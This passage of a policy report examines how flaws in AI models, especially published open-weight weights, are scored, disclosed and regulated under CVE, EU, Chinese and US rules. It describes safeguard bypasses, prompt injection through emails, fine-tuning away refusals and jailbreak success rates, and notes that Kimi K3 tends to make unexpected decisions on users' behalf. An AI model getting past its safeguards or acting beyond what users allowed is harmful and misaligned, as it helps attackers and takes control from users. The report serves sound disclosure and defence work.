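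- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no mitigation will be available soon, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but one that does so today gives attackers no new capability, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

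The scale gives conflicting results for published weights. Nobody can patch the copies, so reviewers would have a reason to raise the level of almost any bypass. But an attacker who can already remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning gains little from a new prompt, which suggests a low level, though someone who can't fine-tune a model may gain a lot from the same prompt. An advisory for an open-weight model would therefore be more useful if it listed the four scores separately, along with the skills the attacker is assumed to have.

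### A warning about a whole class of models

On March 19, 2020, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can look for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give it a different label of the attacker's choosing.

In one of CERT/CC's examples, an altered audio clip makes a speech recognition system transcribe words the attacker chose. In another, specially made glasses cause a facial recognition system to identify the wearer as someone else. Researchers also used stickers on a closed road to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. Finding such an input took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

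CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It advised developers to test their models against known attacks, put other defences around them, and include manipulated examples in the training data, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. It also named two defences that fail once the attacker knows about them: preprocessing inputs and hiding the information an attacker uses to work out which changes will fool the model.

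CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none, because the notice wasn't about a particular product. Readers had to work out for themselves whether it applied to them, which was difficult because companies often don't disclose how their products learn. The notice also shows a severity score of 0, but only because nobody had filled in the underlying measurements. Software that sorts notices by score would still put this one at the bottom.

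### Would a CVE identifier help?

Three of the four people who wrote VU#425163 also helped write *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which considers what would happen if flaws like this one had CVE identifiers. The paper explains that much of vulnerability management depends on these identifiers. A scanner identifies the software on a computer, then looks up the CVE identifiers for that version. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one, and US agencies usually understand an order to patch all "known" vulnerabilities to mean those in the database. An organisation can therefore easily overlook a flaw that has no identifier.

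Spring and colleagues imagined assigning identifiers both to learning algorithms and to "model objects", meaning particular trained models. There was a precedent for algorithms in CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in MD5, a method of calculating a short code from a file. Researchers had learned to make different files produce the same code, and people could respond by switching to a better method. An identifier for gradient descent would apply to almost every neural network, and no one could resolve it because gradient descent has no comparable replacement. An identifier for one trained model would be easier to act on, since a deployer could check for that model and replace it.

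Spring and colleagues hoped that identifiers would help academic researchers, who know a lot about these flaws, communicate with the people who run the systems. The security company Zafran similarly argues that without shared names, researchers describe the same AI problem in different ways and defenders take longer to respond. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) adds that existing databases were designed for fixed code and don't account for flaws that come from training data or a model's behaviour.

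### What the CVE programme accepts today

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), organisations that assign CVE identifiers may not refuse one solely because a product uses AI, and they should assign one whether or not a fix is available. Flaws in published weights could therefore receive identifiers, but other rules make this less likely, as the table shows. The last column is a prediction, because the CVE Program leaves difficult cases to the judgement of the organisation assigning the identifier.

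| Flaw | Relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard bypass | Getting past a detector usually doesn't count unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern | Usually no identifier |
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | Well-known changes by an authorised user shouldn't count | No identifier |
| Backdoor | A product that someone has altered to make it malicious may count | Possibly an identifier |
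| Memorised personal data | There must be a security impact, such as a breach of confidentiality | Disputed |
| Prompt injection | An application that handles prompts insecurely can violate a security policy | An identifier for the application |

Flaws in applications that use AI models can already be given identifiers. The Luxembourg response centre CIRCL lists CVE-2025-10875, a flaw in how a Salesforce programming tool handled text that it passed to a language model. It affected versions before 1.11.6, so users could fix it by updating. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, also has a catalogue of general types of weakness that includes a type for this flaw. But MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, acknowledges that separating attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible is still difficult.

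The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, opposes most identifiers for model weights. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. If an application passes an attacker's commands to a database, the application is at fault, because the database is working as designed. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a model that responds to a malicious prompt is behaving as it was trained to, and the application should have controlled access or checked the prompt. Since nearly all models share these weaknesses, an identifier would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA says deliberate backdoors may be an exception, because they are specific to particular weights files.

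This is a good argument against assigning a CVE identifier to every new prompt that defeats a model's refusals. It is less convincing when one version of a model leaks a password or has much weaker safeguards than the next, because a deployer could respond by switching versions. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run them without the application that is supposed to provide the protection. NVIDIA describes CVE identifiers as a way to track fixable weaknesses, but the CVE programme's rules don't require a fix.

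The organisations running the programme seem to agree with NVIDIA that most flaws are in applications, not in the models themselves. A working group was drafting guidance on AI products in October 2025, and the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record this as its view. More recent work has mainly been about using AI to find flaws. A forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July discussed the extra work that these discoveries create, and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's software.

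Developers can also narrow the scope themselves. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products, including flaws in distributed software that users must act to fix. This seems to cover gpt-oss, but OpenAI excludes bypasses and other problems with a model's behaviour and directs people to its safety channels. If a developer declines to assign an identifier to a flaw that is already public, the CVE programme can ask another organisation to assign one, provided it agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability. A finder can also ask CERT/CC for a notice with a VU number, which doesn't require a CVE identifier.

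### What a model advisory would need

An advisory for published model weights would need much the same parts as one for a controller, but it would have to cover files that people copy, rename and alter. Most of these parts exist separately.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weight identifiers | Hashes, which are codes calculated from a file's contents | Routine use of hashes in notices about model flaws |
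| List of derivatives | Lists on Hugging Face of models whose uploaders name the original | Undeclared and private derivatives, and tests of which ones have the flaw |
| Affected configurations | Fields in FLARE-AI for the version and the steps to reproduce a flaw | A standard way to describe settings, filters and tools |
| Tested defences | General advice such as CERT/CC's, and published experiments | An agreed test that shows how well a defence works on a particular model |
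| Channel to holders | Model pages, hosting companies and some lists of downloaders | A way to reach people who got their copies elsewhere |

A model's name isn't enough to identify it, because people upload altered versions under the same or similar names. A file's hash is more precise, since changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. Hugging Face displays hashes for large files, and CSAF, the format for industrial advisories, has a field for them. A company could search its computers for a flawed file by its hash, even if someone had renamed the file. But the search would miss compressed or fine-tuned versions, because their hashes are different.

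The advisory therefore also needs a list of derivatives. Hugging Face's lists are a good start, but they depend on uploaders being honest and careful. Methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights could find some of the derivatives missing from those lists. Someone would then have to test the derivatives, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw or made it worse. Until then, the advisory could mark them as "under investigation", as VEX statements do for other products.

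The configuration matters because a flaw such as prompt injection is much more dangerous in some products than in others. The advisory should state what tools the model had, which filters were running, whether its weights were compressed, and how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. It should also report results for single prompts and conversations separately, because the two differed widely in Chang and colleagues' tests.

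For each defence, the advisory should give the success rate of attacks with and without it, and say whether the attackers knew about it. Otherwise a deployer could install a filter that stops the published prompt but not a slightly different one. The tests should also include ordinary requests, because deployers will probably switch off a filter that blocks too many of them.

Hugging Face is the most obvious place to publish the notice, because many people who have the model downloaded it there and new users will see the notice before they download. The site already labels files in which a scanner has found suspicious code. Developers can also require people to share an email address before downloading, which gives them a list of people to warn. The list won't include anyone who got the weights elsewhere or through a derivative model, and a person who downloaded the model for a company may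 have left the company. Hosting companies can contact their customers, including some who don't know which model they are using.

A public notice also reaches people who want to misuse the model, so the finder should leave out any working prompt and give it privately to the hosts and deployers who need it to test their filters.

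## What the law requires and forbids

Some laws restrict whom developers and finders can tell about a flaw, and when. Since September 2026, manufacturers that sell in the EU have had to report a flaw within 24 hours if attackers are using it. China requires vendors to report any flaw to the government within two days and limits what finders may publish. The US mostly leaves these decisions to the people involved. Legislators wrote most of these rules for products that vendors can update, so it is often unclear how the rules apply to published model weights.

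| Law | Does it cover published weights? | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | If there is no fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Doubtful for weights alone; yes as part of a commercial product | Manufacturers, to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, for flaws attackers are using | The first reports are still due |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers of the most capable models, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The report is still due |
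| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Unclear | Vendors, to the industry ministry | Two days | Early publication goes through the government |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Yes, for the largest models | Developers, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The report is still due |

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. It covers industrial controllers but not medical devices, which have their own rules. Most of the act applies from December 11, 2027, but the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that these duties cover products already on the market, and another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, adds that they continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have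 to search their old products for flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news story can start the time limit for reporting.

The official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It requires a report when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw. The manufacturer reports in three steps:

- **Within 24 hours of becoming aware:** an early warning.
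- **Within 72 hours:** general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do.
- **Within 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available":** a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the remedy and, if known, the attacker.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page mentions only a "corrective measure" when it describes the last deadline. The act's own wording is wider, which matters for products that nobody can patch. Suppose attackers had first used the flaw in Rockwell's controllers in October 2026. Rockwell had already told operators to lock the program with the mode switch, so its final report would probably have been due within weeks, even though no patch was coming. If a flaw has neither a patch nor a defence, the 14-day period for the final report never starts, but the response team can ask for interim reports.

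The manufacturer also has to inform affected users, "and where appropriate all users", about the flaw and any defences they can apply. If it doesn't inform them in time, the response team may do so instead. In practice, a developer that has published a model's weights would have to tell everyone. The act doesn't require the notice to explain how the attack works, so for a flaw that attackers are already using, this amounts to mitigation-first publication.

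Under the act, the authorities must share information about a flaw that has no corrective or mitigating measure only on "a need-to-know basis". ENISA adds a reported flaw to the European vulnerability database after some remedy is available and the manufacturer agrees. The response team can also delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, for example while the parties are coordinating disclosure. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that a single register of unpatched flaws will be an extraordinary target. If an attacker stole the register, a flaw in published weights would stay useful to them for longer than one whose patch was a week away.

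The act does not require finders to report flaws, but they can report any flaw to a response team or ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. The act does not forbid finders to publish. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to publish details of the flaws they have fixed, once an update is available. They have no equivalent duty for a flaw that they can't fix and that nobody is known to have exploited.

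### Whether weights count as a product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products, including components that a company sells separately. It defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, from March 2026, explains that computer code generally means either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. A file of model weights is neither, since it holds numbers that another program reads, so under this definition it looks more like data than software.

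A good argument on the other side is that the program does nothing useful without the weights. The same draft treats software that a device needs, such as a printer driver, as part of the device, even if the owner downloads it separately. By this reasoning, a company that sells an AI application can't avoid responsibility for the weights by having customers download them from a different site. Weights that a developer publishes without an application are a harder case. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the final guidance, which the Commission published in July, leaves the overlap with the AI Act to possible later guidance. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

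The act covers some hosted models more clearly than downloadable ones, even though operators can fix hosted models quickly. It usually doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. But if a company offers a phone app that depends on a model on the company's own servers, the server software counts as part of the app.

Even if weights are software, many developers give them away, and the act's main rules don't cover free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially. To count as free and open-source, software must have public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Nobody has settled what counts as a model's source code. It could be the weights themselves, or the training program and data, which most developers keep private. A licence that forbids certain uses would probably also disqualify a model.

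It can be just as hard to decide whether the supply is commercial. According to Orrick, a company that charges for one version of its open-source software and gives away another usually has only light duties for the free one. But free software can still count as commercial if the company uses it to make money from other services. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and sells access to the model on its own servers. It could argue that these are free and paid versions of one product, but a regulator could reply that the free weights advertise the paid service.

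The act places lighter duties on "stewards", organisations that support open-source software without selling it. A steward needs a security policy and has to report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development, but it can't be fined under the act. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use its reporting system "once applicable", while manufacturers have had to use it since September. Hosting files in an open repository does not by itself make a company a distributor, so Hugging Face probably has no duty under the act to warn people who download a flawed model.

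Companies that build products with someone else's weights have clearer obligations. If Cursor's coding tool contains a version of Kimi and is sold in the EU, Cursor is responsible for the security of the whole tool. From December 2027, if it finds a flaw in a component, it will have to tell whoever maintains the component, address the flaw in its own product, and share any modification it develops to do so. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. These rules could spread warnings along the chain of derivatives better than anything model developers do voluntarily, but they don't cover hobbyists who give their derivatives away.

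### What the act expects when a flaw can't be fixed

From December 2027, manufacturers must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay" and design products so that security updates can reach them. They must usually do this for at least five years. No developer can meet these requirements in full for published weights.

The act has some flexibility. Orrick writes that when a requirement doesn't suit a product, the July guidance lets the manufacturer document the problem and use compensating measures instead. A manufacturer may also limit its fixes to the newest version of its software, if users of older versions can upgrade for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. A developer could therefore offer a corrected model in place of a flawed one. A corrected model that needs twice as much memory would not qualify, because some users would have to buy new hardware.

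The act's definition of an exploited flaw may limit its use more than any of this. The attacker must have used the flaw in a system "without permission of the system owner". Someone who hides instructions in an email that a company's assistant then obeys meets that condition. But if someone downloads a model, bypasses its safeguards and asks for help with malware, the system belongs to the attacker, so the developer would have nothing to report, even if the malware later hurt thousands of people. The act protects people from attacks on products they own, and misuse of an open-weight model often involves no such attack.

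### The AI Act's reporting duties

The EU's AI Act clearly covers published weights. It regulates developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. De Gregorio notes that a foreign developer comes under the Act by making a model available in the EU, for example on Hugging Face.

Under the EU AI Act, a model's developer must report serious incidents only if the model has "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible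 disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The act sets no number of days, but the general-purpose AI code of practice does. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the act. Those who sign commit to a first report within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the flaw stays in published weights, it isn't obvious when the incident is resolved. The developer could reasonably say it ends when the harm stops, but someone else could use the same flaw a month later.

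These duties concern harm that has already happened, so a finder's report of a bypass doesn't trigger them. The developer of an open-weight model may also never learn of the harm, because it has no logs of how people use their copies. Özcan and colleagues write that the code acknowledges this difficulty and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, while Meta publicly refused to sign it in July 2025.

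Modified models create another gap in reporting duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it has no duty under these provisions to report what happens next.

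### How far the open-source exemption goes

The AI Act exempts developers of some open models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that use the models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so their developers must still report incidents.

In May 2025, De Gregorio argued that the meaning of "free and open-source" was ambiguous. A strict reading would require public training data and deny most open-weight models the exemption, while a loose reading might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The act's wording favours the looser reading, because it requires public weights and information about the model's architecture and use but does not mention publishing the data. The Commission's guidelines, published two months later, narrow the exemption in other ways.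 A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it sets conditions once a product has a certain number of users. The risk of dangerous models escaping scrutiny applies mainly to capable models that fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

### What the Commission can do about existing copies

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's page *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The later deadline applies to some older open-weight models.

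The European Commission can demand information, test a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the weights have been published, the developer can delete its own download page and stop offering the model through its servers. Companies in the EU would probably stop building products with the model, and hosting companies would have a strong reason to stop hosting it.

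That could protect people who use the model through a host and would slow the spread of new copies. But a recall normally means retrieving or disabling a product, and the developer can do neither here. Anyone could upload the weights again under a new name. The power is most useful in the first days after a release, or before it, when the Commission could still ask for changes. After that, telling deployers how to protect themselves may do more good than an order to the developer.

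### China's vulnerability rules

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, so China's disclosure rules matter to people who run these models elsewhere. Three government bodies issued the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2021, and they took effect that September. They apply to vendors of "network products", including hardware and software, and to people in China who find, collect or publish flaws. The regulations don't mention AI models, so it is uncertain, as in the EU, whether they cover weights. A cautious Chinese company would probably assume they do, at least for flaws that threaten the people running the model.

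Under Article 7, a vendor that learns of a flaw must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must include the product, the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and the harm it could do. Unlike the reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act, this one applies even if no one has used the flaw in an attack. The vendor must also repair the flaw promptly and tell users, including companies further down the supply chain, if they need to act.

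In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell vulnerability and followed ordinary good practice by reporting it to the software's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

A finder who reports a flaw to Moonshot should therefore assume that the Chinese government will know about it within days. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares such reports with other bodies, including part of China's main civilian intelligence service. For a patchable flaw, this gives the state a head start of perhaps a few weeks. A backdoor or a reliable prompt injection in published weights could be useful for years against foreign companies that run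 the model.

Withholding the details from Moonshot would be a poor choice, because the company is best placed to warn its customers and correct the next model. A finder outside China could instead tell Moonshot, hosts and large deployers at the same time, so that the hosts and deployers can start on defences immediately. The timing matters less for a safeguard bypass, since an intelligence service can remove a model's refusals without help.

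Article 9 forbids finders in China to share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's vendor. A researcher in Shanghai could tell Meta about a flaw in a Meta model, but could not tell CERT/CC or Hugging Face. Nor could the researcher warn an American company that hosts Kimi about a flaw in that model. Sending one report to several recipients, as FLARE-AI allows, could easily break this rule.

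Article 9 also forbids publishing a flaw before the vendor has provided *xiubu cuoshi*, roughly "patching measures". An exception allows earlier publication, without which an unfixable flaw would have to stay secret forever. A finder who thinks early publication is necessary must assess the matter with the vendor and report it to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which arrange their own assessment before publication. The finder therefore can't set the date alone, and the rules give the ministries no deadline.

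The vendor might also satisfy the first rule by publishing a workaround, such as a filter. This is uncertain, because finders must, under a later clause of the same article, publish "patching or preventive measures" along with the flaw, which suggests that the drafters distinguished patching from preventive measures. Article 9 separately bans tools made for exploiting flaws, and a working bypass prompt might count as one.

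China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, raised penalties for security violations and added a provision on AI but did not resolve these questions. According to Özcan and colleagues, the country's 2023 rules for generative AI services mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights.

### Duties on developers in the United States

US federal law has rules for particular products, such as medical devices, but no general reporting deadline like the EU's 24 hours or China's two days. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the remaining federal guidance on managing AI risks was voluntary.

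California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

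The law's definition of an incident leaves out most of the flaws that finders report. It covers the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model if someone is hurt, certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers therefore don't have to report a bypass that gives instructions for a chemical weapon until the harm occurs. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but also concerns incidents. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so either law may change.

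### Legal protection for researchers

The main legal danger for US security researchers has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges for "good-faith security research". It defined this as testing designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to improve security or safety. The policy doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing, and the department can change it.

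Researchers who study published weights need this protection less. They can run the model on their own computers, so they don't enter anyone else's system, and the developer can't close their accounts. People who test hosted models depend on the developer for access. In 2024, researchers asked for AI safety testing to be exempted from a copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. The Librarian of Congress refused, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' control of their platforms, not from the locks that the law covers.

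The Justice Department's policy is also about security flaws in computers, and it is unclear whether testing a hosted model for offensive or dangerous answers would always fall under it. A researcher with the company's permission is safer, but that permission may come with a confidentiality agreement like those Anthropic and OpenAI use.

No general US law requires a finder to wait for a patch before publishing. A finder who has signed nothing can announce a flaw in an open-weight model the day they find it. Publishing the model's dangerous answers is riskier, because it is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it for violence. A researcher who wants to warn people lacks that intent, but leaving the instructions out of the notice avoids a dispute about it.

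## Which practices carry over to AI models

Where the law leaves a finder free to choose, the finder can take some guidance from people who disclose flaws in controllers and implants. They set a deadline, publish the defence but withhold the attack, and issue an advisory that holders can use for years. But with published weights it is not safe to assume, as they can, that almost everyone who reads the warning wants protection, or that turning a description of a flaw into an attack takes much more work.

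### How model holders differ from device holders

An operator who reads about the stolen key in Rockwell's controllers wants to secure the controller, and nobody with a pacemaker wants a stranger to control the device. But some people who download a model want it to help them hurt others, and they can use a notice about weak safeguards to choose which version to keep.

Readers of Rockwell's advisory also had to extract the key before they could exploit the flaw, but a safeguard bypass may be a paragraph of ordinary language that anyone who has it can use. Even a summary can reveal most of it, because a language model can turn a one-sentence description of an approach into dozens of prompts and try them all. Chang and colleagues automated their attacks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model.

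Bypasses are also quick to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time with 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some models and requests are much harder than others, but keeping one bypass secret clearly doesn't stop a patient attacker for long. A bypass that works on one model may also work on hosted models, which their operators can still fix.

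Finally, weights don't wear out as controllers do. An attacker can use any method invented since a model's release, while the model's defences stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report* found that prompt injection succeeded less often over 2025 as training methods improved, but better training only helps new models.

Old weights lose some of their appeal as better ones appear. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. An attacker who wants the most capable open model will therefore keep moving to newer ones. A bypass for an old model matters less once a newer model gives better help and is just as easy to bypass.

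### Do software's disclosure norms suit AI?

People in AI were already borrowing from computer security in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two of its critics, master's students at Brown University, also borrowed from computer security when they built and published their own version to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several.

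*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against assuming that these norms suit AI. In their framework, publication does more harm if attackers can use the information and couldn't have found it themselves. It does more good if it leads more people to work on a defence, and if an effective defence is possible and easy to spread. These criteria favour disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers can also find many software flaws without help, so secrecy prevents less harm.

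Mechanical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how someone with the key to one door in a building could work out the master key for all of them. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing the method, though publishing a flaw like this would have been normal in computer security.

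Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be more like the locks, because it often exploits people's habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that people could misuse would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, though the other benefits of publication might still justify it.

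Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research such as new text generators, not flaws in released models, but their framework is useful for both. No one can deliver a complete fix for a bypass in published weights, which counts against publishing it. But attackers can probably find a bypass themselves, which makes publishing it less harmful. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone": they can use the information but couldn't have discovered it. If the information is a prompt that works when pasted, this zone includes people with almost no technical skill.

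Two years later, *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) examined how vulnerability disclosure itself should change. It found that fixes for AI models tend to be expensive and incomplete. In one competition to make image classifiers resist altered pictures, the winning method reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on more than a billion images, yet altered pictures still fooled the classifier more than half the time. OpenAI once left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A defence against one attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another.

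Lohn and Hoffman advised finders to emphasise mitigations over patches and to inform the people who run AI systems as well as the vendors. They noted that the British government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no benefit in fixing one flaw in such software. Applying this policy to AI would leave users unaware of many risks, since most models have some vulnerability that nobody can completely fix.

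The experience of Rockwell's and Medtronic's customers supports this advice. Lohn and Hoffman's recommendation that finders publish working exploits more often is less sound today. They considered this fairly safe because attacks on AI were unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image classifier at one angle but not another. Attacks that use text don't depend on angles or lighting. When Struppek and colleagues tried the public bypass for DeepSeek's older model on its successor, the bypass succeeded 100% of the time across the dangerous subjects they tested.

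Lohn and Hoffman's other reason for sharing exploits still holds. Fine-tuning makes each company's version of a model slightly different, so a security team can't tell from the version number whether its copy has a flaw and may have to try the attack. Some deployers therefore need the working prompt, though it doesn't have to be public.

### The case against security by obscurity

A finder who withholds anything may be told that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the lessons of this tradition to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it can create false confidence and lead to weaker designs.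 They also argue that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone has found, and that publishing attacks teaches other designers what to avoid.

By Kerckhoffs' standard, refusals that fail as soon as someone finds the right wording were never secure, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that they will fail. But the standard doesn't require a finder to publish the wording. Hall and colleagues themselves write that security researchers generally favour releasing information in stages and expect a paper about an attack to include ways to defend against it.

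*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a related argument for publishing weights, which is that broad access lets more researchers inspect a model and find its flaws together. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open-source code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Researchers do study open-weight models, but developers can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

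Some developers also discourage researchers from studying their models. Casper and colleagues write that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer researchers a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. Some use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder tests of their safeguards.

Opponents of secrecy can also argue that people have exaggerated the danger of open models. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggested in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic's Mythos model had leaked in April. By Lambert's account, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since become about as capable as Mythos, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. On October 30, after a surge of critical software flaws, Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about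 open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but was nervous about it. Lambert pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. That is a good reason not to assume the worst about hacking, where defenders can patch the targeted software, but it is much less reassuring about biological weapons.

### Embargoes after release

An embargo on a flaw in published weights gives people time to confirm the report and prepare defences, as it does for a device. If a bypass also works on hosted models, the embargo can end once the operators of those models have fixed them. OpenAI fixed the bypass that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent in one business day.

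A few days or weeks of secrecy will usually be enough, rather than the 90 days that many finders allow for software. Longer secrecy does little to stop attackers who can find another bypass by trial and error, and one forwarded message can leak a short prompt in full.

### Kimi K3 and the days before the weights came out

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, an embargo can work much as it does for ordinary software. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, made it available through its own apps and servers, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot said it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to make the rollout reliable. It also listed three limitations of the model, including a tendency to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, but none concerned misuse.

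On July 23, the British and American government testing centres published an assessment of K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test based on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. But K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

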